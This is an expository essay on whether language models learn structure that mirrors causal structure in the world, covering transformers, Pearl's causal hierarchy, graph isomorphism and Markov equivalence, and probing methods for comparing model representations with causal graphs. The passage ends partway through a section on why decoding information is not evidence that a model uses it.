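# Do language models learn structure that mirrors the causal structure of the world?

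## What the question asks

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its developers train it on a very large collection of human writing, and in its basic form this training uses nothing else. The people who wrote it experience causes and effects and often mention them. Researchers disagree about whether a model learns only the patterns of the writing or also some of the structure of the world that the writing describes, including what causes what.

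A competent reader would expect the glass to shatter in "She dropped the glass on the tile floor and it" and to roll away in "She dropped the glass on the thick carpet and it". A language model that continues both sentences correctly may have learned something about glass and floors, for instance that glass is brittle and that a hard surface stops a falling object more abruptly than a soft one. Or it may have learned only that "shattered" is common after "glass" and "tile" and rarer after "glass" and "carpet". Either is enough for these two sentences, but the difference matters for sentences nobody has written before and for questions about what would happen if somebody changed the floor.

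### How a transformer predicts the next token

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector called an embedding. Training gives similar embeddings to tokens that appear in similar contexts.

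The embedding is the starting value of what researchers call the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers of the network communicate by reading from it and adding to it. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a position draw weighted information from earlier positions. At the word "it" in the glass sentence, one attention head (a layer has several, working in parallel) might put most of its weight on "glass" and copy over information about what "it" refers to, while another might fetch "tile". A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), stripped of its symbols,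 each layer does this:

new vector = old vector + attention's update + feed-forward update

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities. Training starts from random parameters. At each of billions of steps, the training procedure compares the predicted probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers then train chatbots further on human ratings of their answers. The prediction objective scores only the predictions of tokens and has no separate term for whether the model represents glass, floors or causes.

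Very small transformers can predict some text without learning causal structure. Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward part can also learn patterns with a gap, in which an earlier token changes what is likely to follow the current one. "Tile … it shattered" and "carpet … it rolled" are both patterns of this kind. A one-layer model could therefore in principle continue both glass sentences correctly from a table of word triples, so success on this pair is not evidence that a model has learned more than such patterns.

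### Causes and the three levels of causal question

Calling the floor a cause of the breakage means that changing the floor, while leaving everything else that matters the same, would change whether the glass breaks or how likely it is to break. Causal structure is the full set of facts about which things directly cause which others, and by what mechanisms. A causal graph represents this structure with one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

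A structural causal model, or SCM, adds the mechanisms. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines an SCM by four components: background variables, whose causes lie outside the model; the variables the model explains; a function for each explained variable that computes its value from its direct causes and its background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. In the simplest case, each explained variable has its own independent background variable, which acts as noise.

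Suppose that half of all homes have a toddler. Parents of toddlers like carpet, so 80% of falls in those homes are onto carpet, against 20% elsewhere. In homes with a toddler it is the toddler who drops the glasses, from knee height. An adult's glass breaks 90% of the time on tile and 50% of the time on carpet, a toddler's 50% and 10%. The graph has three nodes and three arrows, from toddler to floor, from toddler to breakage and from floor to breakage. (The numbers are invented, and assume that glasses fall equally often in both kinds of home.)

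In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. The example gives a different number at each level.

Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another. Of the glasses that fell on carpet, 80% fell in homes with toddlers, where 10% broke, and 20% fell in other homes, where 50% broke. Overall, 18% of the glasses that fell on carpet broke (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%), compared with 82% of those that fell on tile.

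An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. If every home were given carpet, regardless of who lived there, the arrow from toddler to floor would be gone, and toddlers would account for half the falls instead of four fifths. The breakage rate would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50%, or 30%. With tile everywhere, it would be 70%. Carpet therefore lowers the breakage rate by 40 percentage points, not the 64 in the raw association. A text predictor trained on honest stories from these homes could match the observed 18% and 82% perfectly and still give a family bad advice about carpet.

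A counterfactual question starts from what happened. Suppose an adult's glass broke on tile. Would it have broken on carpet? Answering requires the noise term, which here is a random number between 0 and 1 that represents how lucky the landing was. The glass breaks if the number is below the breakage rate for that floor and that person. This glass broke, so its number was below 0.9. It would also have broken on carpet if the number was below 0.5, and the chance of that is five in nine, or about 56%. If luck on carpet were independent of luck on tile, the chance would be 50%. Both versions of the mechanism give the same percentages for everything in the two paragraphs above.

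That gap is an example of a general result by Bareinboim and colleagues, who prove that data from one level almost never settle questions at a higher level. For example, rain makes mud more probable, and mud makes it more probable that it rained in the past few hours, but the association alone doesn't show which causes the other. Pearl concludes that a learning system which works only from associations cannot reason about new actions, however much data it has. His argument would nearly settle the matter if text were like a shop's sales records. Whether the limit applies to a model trained on text is open to dispute, because people also write about experiments, repairs and accidents, and state outright what caused what.

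### From world to text to model

A language model learns about the world only from what people write, and people write about only some events. Structure can be lost when people describe events or when developers train the model on that text.

Language models trained on text learn about the world through what people write. Writers leave out what everybody knows, dwell on what is unusual, make mistakes, lie and write fiction. They rarely mention a glass that lands on carpet and survives, for example, so how often dropped glasses break in text is a poor guide to how often they actually break. If two different causal structures would have led people to write exactly the same things, a model cannot learn from text alone which one is real.

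Training rewards a language model only for predicting text well, and a model can do that with an internal structure quite unlike the source of the text. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes a model that could direct a driver through New York almost without error. Yet the model had not learned a correct map of the streets, even though the street plan had shaped the routes in its training data.

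### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that a model "has learned the causal structure of the world" may mean several different things, and evidence for a weak version of the claim often does not support a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that the model encodes which things go together, so that its internal vectors place glass nearer to shattering than to evaporating. A stronger claim is that it encodes relations among things, such as that the glass lands on the floor and that the glass is what shatters. An early sign of this came from word embeddings. Millière and Buckner recall that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". In this example, one relation corresponds, at least roughly, to one direction in the vector space.

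An even stronger claim is that the model encodes the direction of causation, for example that an impact causes glass to break rather than the breaking causing the impact. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes a study in which language models distinguished commonplace events from improbable, impossible and nonsensical ones. This doesn't show that they encode causal direction, because a model could make these distinctions by learning which things occur together, without learning what causes what.

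The strongest claim is that the model uses the encoding to produce its answers. A vector can contain information that no later layer uses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested separately for the presence and use of information in a small transformer trained on move lists from the game Othello. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors, to recover the state of the board. Then they altered the vectors and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

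In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, published in The Gradient, Li later illustrated the difference with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves, and after many games it begins to call out legal moves itself. This could be mimicry. Then somebody finds birdseed on the sill, laid out like the current board, which shows that the crow keeps a record of the game. Someone rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position. Only this last result gives good reason to think that the crow relies on the seeds to choose its moves.

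Whether a model uses a structure is partly a separate question from the other three, since it might use only a crude association. The claim worth testing is that a model learns relations with a direction and also uses them when it answers. A world model is an internal structure that corresponds to part of the world and that the system uses in this way, although Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that the term has no agreed definition. She describes a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that ranks models by the questions they can answer, using the solar system as an example. A look-up table holds a fixed set of answers. A map can show which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, which has moving parts, can show where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can work out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier, which is a question on Pearl's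 upper levels. Mitchell compared language models' word vectors to maps and their tracking of characters in a story to orreries, but at the time she knew of little evidence for anything like a causal simulator.

### The rival hypothesis

The sceptical alternative is that surface statistics explain all of a model's performance. These are patterns in which words follow each other or appear together, regardless of what the words mean. Li and colleagues describe them as a long list of correlations that do not reflect a causal model of the process that produced the text.

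In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that converses perfectly by looking up a stored reply to anything a questioner might type. Millière and Buckner propose treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis, the deflationary account that stands until evidence refutes it. Milder versions of this account deserve more attention, because some learning systems do work this way. Mitchell describes a network trained to recognise malignant skin lesions that learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, because the two tended to occur together in its training images. Another system seemed able to judge whether one sentence implied a second, but it relied on superficial cues such as how many words the two shared. Its accuracy dropped sharply once researchers removed that cue.

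Cases like these can be used to test a model. "She dropped the glass on the tile floor, where the movers had left a folded duvet, and it" contains the words that normally lead to "shattered", so a model that relies on them will predict the wrong continuation. One correct answer proves little, however, because a defender of surface statistics can always propose another pattern, such as one involving "duvet". This explanation becomes less believable as the proposed patterns multiply and the test sentences get stranger, but behaviour alone rarely rules it out, which is why much of the research examines the models' internal workings.

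A system that only predicts the next token could still have a world model. Some sceptics say it cannot, a mistake that Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. A piano only strikes strings with hammers, but it still produces harmony. A world model in a transformer would consist of arithmetic learned from the statistics of text, so the dispute is about how that arithmetic is organised, and in particular whether some part of it represents the glass and the floor and is used to predict what happens when the glass falls.

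### An early statement of the strong claim

The blogger Philosophy Bear argued for a strong form of the opposite view in *Recent advances in natural language processing*, a 2019 essay written soon after the release of GPT-2. Philosophy Bear claimed that statistical relationships between words are "isomorphic to the relations between things in the world", which means, roughly, that the parts of the two structures can be paired one to one so that every relation carries over. Models are also transitive, on this argument: if x models y and y models z, then x models z. A good enough statistical model of words is therefore also a model of the world. A writer called Dragon God, in a later version of the argument, gives the example that "dogs are mammals" is more frequent in text than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are in fact mammals.

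Philosophy Bear's best example is chess. In a file of recorded games, the rules of chess become the grammar of the notation, so a system that masters the grammar has mastered the rules. The essay concedes that in ordinary language only the patterns in true sentences mirror the world, and that even then the match is "inexact".

If text models the world and a language model models text, whether the language model also models the world depends on what "models" means. If it means an exact isomorphism, the relation is transitive, but neither premise holds, because text does not match the world exactly and no language model matches text exactly. If it means a partial match, both premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. Some of the regularity in text comes from how things are, and some from how people like to write. A language model that captured only the habits of writing would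 resemble text in many respects and the world in hardly any.

The essay also supports its first premise by claiming that language works because of the isomorphism. But language can work with much less, because people bring their own knowledge of the world to it. For example, a friend who hears "I dropped it on the tiles" doesn't need an explanation of brittleness.

Even if every premise is granted, the conclusion doesn't establish that a model learns causal structure. That dogs are mammals is a fact about classification, and being a dog doesn't cause an animal to be a mammal. Transitivity also doesn't show that a model uses the structure it contains when it answers. The step most in need of proof is the one from predicting text well to having internal relations that match those in the world, have the right direction, and affect the output. Testing that step requires a definition of "match"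 strict enough that a model could fail to meet it.

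## When two labelled graphs have the same structure

Graph theory provides a strict definition of a match. A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge links two nodes. In a directed graph the edges are arrows, so an arrow from Rain to Wet differs from an arrow from Wet to Rain. In a labelled graph the nodes, and sometimes the edges, have names or types. Chemists describe molecules this way. In *On Finding All Connected Maximum-Sized Common Subgraphs in Multiple Labeled Graphs* (2025), node labels give the type of atom and edge labels give the type of bond.

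A causal graph is a directed graph whose node labels are the names of variables. Take four variables for one street on one day: whether it rained, whether a sprinkler ran, whether the pavement is wet and whether it is slippery. The graph has three arrows:

Rain → Wet, Sprinkler → Wet, Wet → Slippery

A second graph has nonsense names:

Blick → Dax, Fep → Dax, Dax → Wug

Two graphs are isomorphic if their nodes can be paired one to one so that u → v is an arrow in the first graph exactly when partner(u) → partner(v) is an arrow in the second. Every arrow in either graph therefore has a counterpart in the other. University of Lethbridge's *Isomorphism of graphs* informally describes isomorphic graphs as identical except for the labels on their nodes. The layout of a drawing doesn't matter either, because a diagram conveys only which pairs of nodes have an edge between them (*Algebraic Graph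 Theory*, 2026).

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the street's four nodes with the four nonsense nodes. Wet is the only node with two incoming arrows, so it must be paired with Dax. Slippery is the only node with no outgoing arrow, so it must be paired with Wug. Rain and Sprinkler can be paired with Blick and Fep in either order. This means 2 of the 24 pairings preserve every arrow, so the graphs are isomorphic.

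Without arrowheads, each graph is three lines that meet at one node. Wet must still be paired with Dax, but the other three nodes can now be paired in any order, which gives six pairings. Four of them pair Slippery with Blick or Fep, which puts an effect of the wet pavement in the position of a cause.

Labels make the test stricter. If nodes have colours, for example, *Graphical Models* (2017) requires an isomorphism to preserve the colours as well as the edges. If the labels are the full names, none of the 24 pairings qualifies, because the two graphs have no names in common. If the labels are only types, and Rain and Blick have the type "weather" while Sprinkler and Fep have the type "device", exactly one pairing qualifies. Labels on the arrows can have the same effect. If the arrows from Rain and Blick are labelled "strong" and those from Sprinkler and Fep "weak", a pairing that preserves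 the arrows and their labels must match Rain with Blick and Sprinkler with Fep.

### When structure fixes what a node stands for

An automorphism is an isomorphism from a graph to itself. The street graph has two automorphisms. One leaves every node in place, and the other swaps Rain with Sprinkler. The nonsense copy therefore had two valid pairings, because the number of valid pairings between a graph and an isomorphic copy always equals the graph's number of automorphisms.

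A single extra arrow in each graph can remove the ambiguity. With Cloud → Rain added to the street and Zop → Blick added to the copy, only 1 of the 120 ways to pair the five nodes preserves every arrow. Rain and Sprinkler can no longer swap, because Rain now has a cause and Sprinkler has none. Cloud and Sprinkler each have no cause and one effect, but they can't swap either, because Sprinkler's effect has two causes and Cloud's has only one. Direction also matters here, because without the arrowheads Sprinkler and Slippery could swap and 2 pairings would qualify.

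Structure alone fixes a node's counterpart exactly when every automorphism leaves that node in place. In the four-node street graph, it fixes the counterparts of Wet and Slippery but not those of Rain and Sprinkler. Similarly, if a fever causes both sweating and a headache, and neither symptom has any other cause or effect in the graph, the arrows alone don't distinguish the two symptoms.

Even a graph with no such symmetry doesn't determine by itself what its nodes stand for. Readers can use the arrows to match Dax with Wet only if they already know that the second graph is a copy of the street. The graph Flu → Fever, Malaria → Fever, Fever → Absence has the same pattern, but its node in Wet's position stands for a fever. For Dax to stand for wet pavement, something other than the arrows has to connect it with pavements.

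### Matching part of a graph

A homomorphism is a weaker kind of match. It sends every arrow of one graph to an arrow of another, but several nodes may share a counterpart. For example, Rain and Sprinkler can both map to Water in the chain Water → Wet → Slippery. The chain is a reasonable summary of the street, but it no longer shows that the pavement can get wet in two separate ways. Some homomorphisms are worthless as evidence of similar structure, because every directed graph can be mapped to a single node with an arrow to itself.

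Subgraph isomorphism is the problem of finding an exact copy of a small graph inside a larger one. *Towards Subgraph Isomorphism Counting with Graph Kernels* (2024) distinguishes two versions, edge-induced and node-induced. The edge-induced version requires only that the larger graph contain every arrow of the small one. The node-induced version, usually just called "induced", also requires that the larger graph have no other arrows among the matched nodes.

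Suppose rain also makes the street slippery directly, by lifting oil out of the tarmac, so the graph gains an arrow from Rain to Slippery. The pattern X → Y → Z then occurs twice in the non-induced sense, once starting from Rain and once from Sprinkler. Only the match starting from Sprinkler is induced, because the other has an extra arrow from its first node to its last. In a causal graph, a missing arrow means that one thing has no direct effect on another, so comparisons of causal structure usually need the induced version.

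A small graph often matches many parts of a larger one. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a procedure that generates an abstract graph, then gives its nodes meanings by finding a matching part of CauseNet, a large graph of causal relations between concepts. When several parts match equally well, the procedure can take the first match, favor concepts with few connections, or score the candidates partly by how close the concepts' word embeddings are. The last option uses information about meaning that the arrows don't contain.

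### What "isostructural" means

Graph theory has no settled definition of "isostructural", and similar phrases also vary in meaning. *A poset metric from the directed maximum common edge subgraph* (2019) calls two graphs "structurally isomorphic" if they match when labels and arrow directions are ignored. The graph library retworkx has a test of the same name that takes arrow direction into account and ignores only the contents of nodes and edges. Reversing the arrow from Wet to Slippery would leave the street graph with the same structure in the first sense, but in the reversed graph, drying the pavement would no longer make it less slippery.

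"Isostructural" is more common in crystallography, where it describes crystals with the same arrangement but different atoms. Chemistry LibreTexts' *Isostructural Crystals* gives calcite, sodium nitrate and iron borate as examples. Such crystals can differ in chemical composition and in the dimensions of their unit cells, the repeating blocks that make up a crystal. "Isomorphous" is stricter. Online Dictionary of Crystallography's *Isomorphous crystals* defines it as having equal cell dimensions and the same symmetry group, with only limited replacement or addition of atoms.

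Crystallographers also do not fully agree on what the looser word, "isostructural", means. Bombicz (2024), in *What is isostructurality?*, complains that the official definition requires "the same structure" but leaves open whether two crystals must have the same symmetries, how much they may differ, and whether the forces between their molecules must match.

Two labelled causal graphs are isostructural if they have the same pattern of edges, including their directions, regardless of node names. The street graph is isostructural with both its nonsense copy and the fever graph.

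### Different causal graphs that fit the same observations

An isomorphism test needs two graphs to compare. A system that learns by observation starts only with a record of which things go together, and several causal graphs can lead to the same record. Three variables are enough to show this:

| Causal graph | A and C, when B is unknown | A and C, when B is known |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | dependent | independent |
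| A ← B ← C | dependent | independent |
| A ← B → C | dependent | independent |
| A → B ← C | independent | dependent |

Rain, Wet and Slippery follow the first row. Learning that it rained raises the probability that the pavement is slippery, but not if we already know that the pavement is wet. The same would hold if both arrows were reversed, or if Wet were a common cause of Rain and Slippery. Graphs that imply the same independencies are called Markov equivalent, and no amount of observational data about these variables can distinguish them without further assumptions.

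The fourth graph is different because B is what *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) calls a collider, since the effects of A and C meet there. For example, Rain and Sprinkler both affect Wet. If rain and sprinkler use are unrelated in general, learning that the sprinkler was off doesn't change the probability of rain. But if you already know the pavement is wet, learning this makes rain more likely.

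Markov equivalence and isomorphism are different relations, and neither implies the other. The common-cause graph in the third row is Markov equivalent to the two chains but isomorphic to neither. Conversely, swapping the labels Rain and Slippery in the street graph produces a graph that is isomorphic to the original but implies different independencies.

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, gave a test for equivalence that needs only the graphs. It applies to directed acyclic graphs, in which no path of arrows leads back to its start. Two such graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton, which is the graph without its arrowheads, and the same v-structures. A v-structure is a collider whose two causes have no edge between them. (*Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) also credits the theorem to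 Frydenberg.)

The street's skeleton is three lines that meet at Wet. Each line can point either way, which gives eight possible graphs:

- Four of them have at most one arrow into Wet. They have no v-structures, so they are all equivalent.
- The other four have two or three arrows into Wet. Each has a different set of v-structures, so each is equivalent only to itself.

The street graph is in the second group, so observation can recover all of its arrows. Rain and Sprinkler collide at Wet, which fixes the two arrows into Wet. If the third arrow ran from Slippery to Wet, Slippery would also collide there with both Rain and Sprinkler, which would imply independencies that are absent from the data. The arrow must therefore run from Wet to Slippery. Four named variables allow 543 acyclic graphs, and only this one implies exactly the independencies in the data.

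The reasoning depends on two assumptions about how causes show up in data. Under the Markov assumption, a variable is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects once its direct causes are known. Under the faithfulness assumption, there are no independencies beyond those the Markov assumption implies. Faithfulness fails when influences cancel out. For instance, a sprinkler that runs only on dry days could keep the pavement equally wet in all weather, so rain would appear to have no effect on it.

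A third assumption, causal sufficiency, rules out unrecorded common causes. *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (2012) examines graphs with exactly the street's shape without this assumption. Only the arrow from Wet to Slippery is then sure to be causal. A hidden factor that affected both Rain and Wet could produce the same independencies as an arrow from Rain to Wet. A hidden common cause of Wet and Slippery, however, would be detectable, because Rain and Slippery would remain dependent even after Wet was known. If the pavement was wet, the absence of rain would suggest that the hidden factor was present, and so would help predict whether the pavement was slippery.

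Earlier proofs of this result assumed no selection bias, which arises when the variables under study affect which cases enter the data. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) proves that a closely related pattern of independencies, the Extended Y-Structure, supports the same conclusion even when selection bias may be present. But selection can still hide the pattern. If a newspaper reported on the street only when somebody had slipped, rain and the sprinkler would no longer be independent in its reports, because a slip on a day without rain would suggest that the sprinkler had been on. Such methods also typically need very large samples to be reliable, according to *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016).

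Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, apply both kinds of ambiguity to world models. They imagine a robot that pushes a red block and a blue block around a table. Two learned models may store the blocks in opposite slots and still make all the same predictions and decisions, so it would be wrong to require identical models. Under the usual assumptions, observation can identify at most the causal graph's skeleton and v-structures, and only after somebody has worked out which variable is which. Renaming the slots doesn't change what the robot should do, provided that its actions are renamed to match, but two Markov equivalent graphs can imply different outcomes for the same push.

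### Counting the differences

Real graphs seldom match exactly, so researchers also measure how far apart they are. Structural Hamming distance compares graphs over the same named nodes by counting the pairs of nodes whose connection differs, whether an arrow is missing, extra or reversed (some versions count a reversal as two). Graph edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one graph into the other, where a change adds, deletes or relabels a node or an edge. Researchers can also give different changes different weights.

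Suppose a system has learned this graph of the street:

Rain → Slippery, Sprinkler → Slippery, Slippery → Wet

Four nodes form six pairs. The system misses two arrows (from Rain and Sprinkler to Wet), adds two (from Rain and Sprinkler to Slippery), and reverses the arrow between Wet and Slippery. Only the pair of Rain and Sprinkler is right, so the structural Hamming distance is 5 out of a possible 6. The graph edit distance is 2, because swapping the labels Wet and Slippery takes two relabellings. If we ignore the labels, the distance is 0, because the graphs have the same structure.

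All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A distance of 0 is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the system has found a pattern with two causes, a middle step and a final effect. Someone who acts on the graph also needs the names to be right, because wrong names could lead them to spread grit on the pavement to dry it.

Both distances also treat all errors of the same type alike. In the correct graph, reversing Wet → Slippery adds 1 to the structural Hamming distance, as does adding a spurious arrow from Rain to Sprinkler. The reversed arrow implies that drying the pavement leaves it as slippery as before, while the spurious arrow does not change the predicted effect of drying it.

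Small differences can also add up. If the structure in a body of text is two edits away from the structure of the world, and a model's structure is two edits away from the text's, the model's structure may be as many as four edits away from the world's. Similarly, Bombicz describes a series of ten crystals in which neighbours pack very similarly, but between the first and the last, one axis of the unit cell grows by 67% and another shrinks by 43%, and the two ends have little in common.

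### The cost of finding a match

The number of pairings grows very fast, from 24 for four nodes to about 2.4 quintillion for twenty. Subgraph isomorphism is NP-complete, which means a proposed match is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also solve a large class of other problems that look equally hard.

Comparing two whole graphs seems to be easier. In 2015 László Babai announced a method that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of nodes but much more slowly than an exponential. He withdrew the claim in January 2017 and restored it five days later.

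These results concern the worst case, and most graphs are far easier. A common shortcut, colour refinement, sorts nodes by their surroundings before any pairings are tried. In the five-node street graph, the first round colours each node by its number of arrows in and out. Rain, Wet and Slippery each get their own colour, but Cloud and Sprinkler share one. The second round compares the neighbours' colours and separates Cloud from Sprinkler, because Cloud leads to Rain and Sprinkler leads to Wet. Only one of the 120 pairings is then left to check. The shortcut fails on undirected graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours, because every round gives all the nodes the same colour.

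Searching for a small pattern in a large graph is also manageable. There are just under a trillion ways to place four nodes in a graph of a thousand, but a search can rule out most of them after placing one or two nodes. No search is needed if both graphs use the same unique names, because the names already pair the nodes and only the arrows are left to compare.

### Analogy as graph matching

When people draw analogies, they often match structures whose parts don't share names. In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in her structure-mapping theory that an analogy aligns relations between things in one domain with relations between things in another, and gives relations priority over attributes such as colour. In the analogy between the atom and the solar system, the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets, and the sun's yellow colour is irrelevant.

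Crouse, Nakos and colleagues, in *Neural Analogical Matching*, list the theory's four constraints and illustrate them with this example:

- One-to-one: each element has at most one counterpart. If "the nucleus is heavier than the electron" goes with "the sun is heavier than the planet", it cannot also go with "the sun is hotter than the planet".
- Parallel connectivity: if two statements correspond, so must the things they are about, in the same order. Matching the statements about weight therefore forces the nucleus to go with the sun.
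- Tiered identicality: relations must match exactly, but functions such as mass and weight may differ if this lets the statements above them match.
- Systematicity: deeply nested statements, such as one relation causing another, take priority over isolated ones.

In graph terms, this is a partial match in which the names of things can differ, the names of relations must be the same, and large connected pieces are preferred. Finding the best match is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem), so programs have to narrow the search.

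The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program by Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, first pairs statements that use the same relation, then pairs the things those statements are about. Finally, it combines the pairs that do not contradict each other. Crouse and colleagues, who trained a neural network to find analogies, consider only pairs whose parts have nearly identical structure. Their description of the atom has 7 elements and that of the solar system has 12, which makes 84 possible pairs. A filter that ignores the names of things but requires all relations and functions to match would leave 11.

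A completed match can also suggest something new about the less familiar domain. The description of the solar system states that the sun's greater mass and the attraction between the sun and the planet cause the planet to revolve around the sun. The description of the atom has a counterpart for every part of this statement except the causal link. Structure-mapping theory adds that link as a candidate inference, that the nucleus's greater mass and the attraction between the nucleus and the electron cause the electron to revolve around the nucleus. This is a hypothesis that only evidence about atoms can settle. Physicists still accept the attraction, but they no longer think that electrons orbit the nucleus.

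## How a match between a model and the world is tested

A language model contains vectors, each with hundreds or thousands of numbers, rather than nodes and arrows that an isomorphism test could compare. To compare a model with the street graph, a researcher has to decide which vectors stand for Rain, Wet and Slippery, and what property of those vectors would count as an arrow. For the nodes, researchers often give the model text that mentions each thing and average the vectors at the mentions. They have no standard way to define the arrows, and the main methods differ mostly in what they count as one.

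### Closeness as a sign of connection

The simplest methods treat two things as connected if their vectors lie close together. For example, each averaged vector in the chain Rain → Wet → Slippery can be pictured as a point on a line, although the arithmetic is the same in thousands of dimensions. A good layout puts Rain at 0, Wet at 1 and Slippery at 2, while a bad layout puts Slippery at 1 and Wet at 2.

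Dirichlet energy is the sum, over all edges, of the squared distance between the vectors at the two ends:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², for every edge between a node i and a node j

The good layout has an energy of 1² + 1² = 2. In the bad layout Rain and Wet are two units apart, so the energy is 2² + 1² = 5. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* to follow a model's vectors while it read a random walk over a grid of unrelated words. Their sum counts each edge once in each direction, which would double both figures here and leave the comparison unchanged.

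Low energy can also occur without a good layout. If all three vectors sit on the same point, the energy is 0, and halving every distance cuts the energy to a quarter without changing the layout's shape. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the energy by the sum of squared distances between all pairs of nodes, connected or not. That sum is 6 for both layouts, so the good one scores 0.33, the lowest possible score for this chain, and the bad one scores 0.83.

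Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini brought to neuroscience in 2008, uses the distances between all pairs. The researcher makes one table of distances in the world and another of distances in the model, then correlates them:

| Pair | Steps apart in the graph | Good layout | Bad layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and Wet | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wet and Slippery | 1 | 1 | 1 |
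| Rain and Slippery | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The correlation with the graph is 1 for the good layout and −0.5 for the bad one. Three pairs are far too few for a real study. Even with many more pairs, they wouldn't be independent because they share nodes, so researchers usually shuffle the node names many times to see how often a random arrangement gives a correlation at least as high.

Alignment by rotation, also called Procrustes analysis, shifts and turns the model's points as one rigid body until they lie as close as possible to the world's points, then measures the remaining gaps. The good layout fits exactly, even if the model's line runs in a different direction through its vector space. The best fit for the bad layout leaves Wet and Slippery each one unit out of place. Some studies allow any linear map, which can also stretch and flatten the space. This is riskier, because a linear map can send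 three vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions to almost any three targets. Studies usually guard against this by fitting the map on some nodes and testing it on others.

Distance is the same in both directions, so reversing every arrow in the street graph would change none of these scores. A good score is also weak evidence for anything beyond association. "Rain", "wet" and "slippery" appear in the same passages, so a model that learned only surface statistics would also place them near each other.

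### Probes and control tasks

A probe is trained to predict a property that the researcher has already labelled, using the model's internal vectors. Suppose we have a thousand short stories, half of which end with the pavement wet, and we record the model's vector h at the last word of each. A linear probe computes w·h + b and predicts "wet" if the result is positive. We fit the weights w and the constant b on some of the stories, and the probe's score is its accuracy on the rest.

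Probes can also test whether a model represents the direction of causation. A bilinear probe takes the vectors u and v of two variables and computes uᵀMv, where M is a table of learned weights. Unlike a distance, its score for Rain and Wet can differ from its score for Wet and Rain. The probe must be tested on variables that were not in its training data, because otherwise it may have learned only that rain is usually a cause.

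A probe's high accuracy may still reflect what the probe has learned more than what the model has. For example, a probe for parts of speech could simply memorise that "walk" goes with "verb", as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks as a baseline. In a control task, each word has a fixed random label, so a probe has to memorise the labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

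Measuring selectivity as well as accuracy can change which representation or probe looks better. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, identified parts of speech about as accurately as probes on a random representation, but with much higher selectivity. They also found that linear and bilinear probes were more selective than small neural network probes of similar accuracy. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports on networks that track parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Probes reached at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends caution when selectivity is low, because the probe may have relied on spurious features and nobody can tell whether it did.

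A control can rule out a shortcut only if that shortcut still works in the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes meant to separate internal states that lead to success from those that lead to failure. Success was more common at some positions in the sequence than at others, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. A probe that beats this control must be using information other than position.

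Critics have found faults in the control tasks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task, which makes it a poor baseline for a property that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random parameters. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, changing the model should not have affected it. Selectivity can therefore warn that a probe may be learning the task itself, but it does not cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the model's.

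### Why decoding is not use

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present, whether or not the model uses it. For example, if a vector stores the number 5, a probe can decode from it that the number is odd, but a network that adds numbers may never use that fact.

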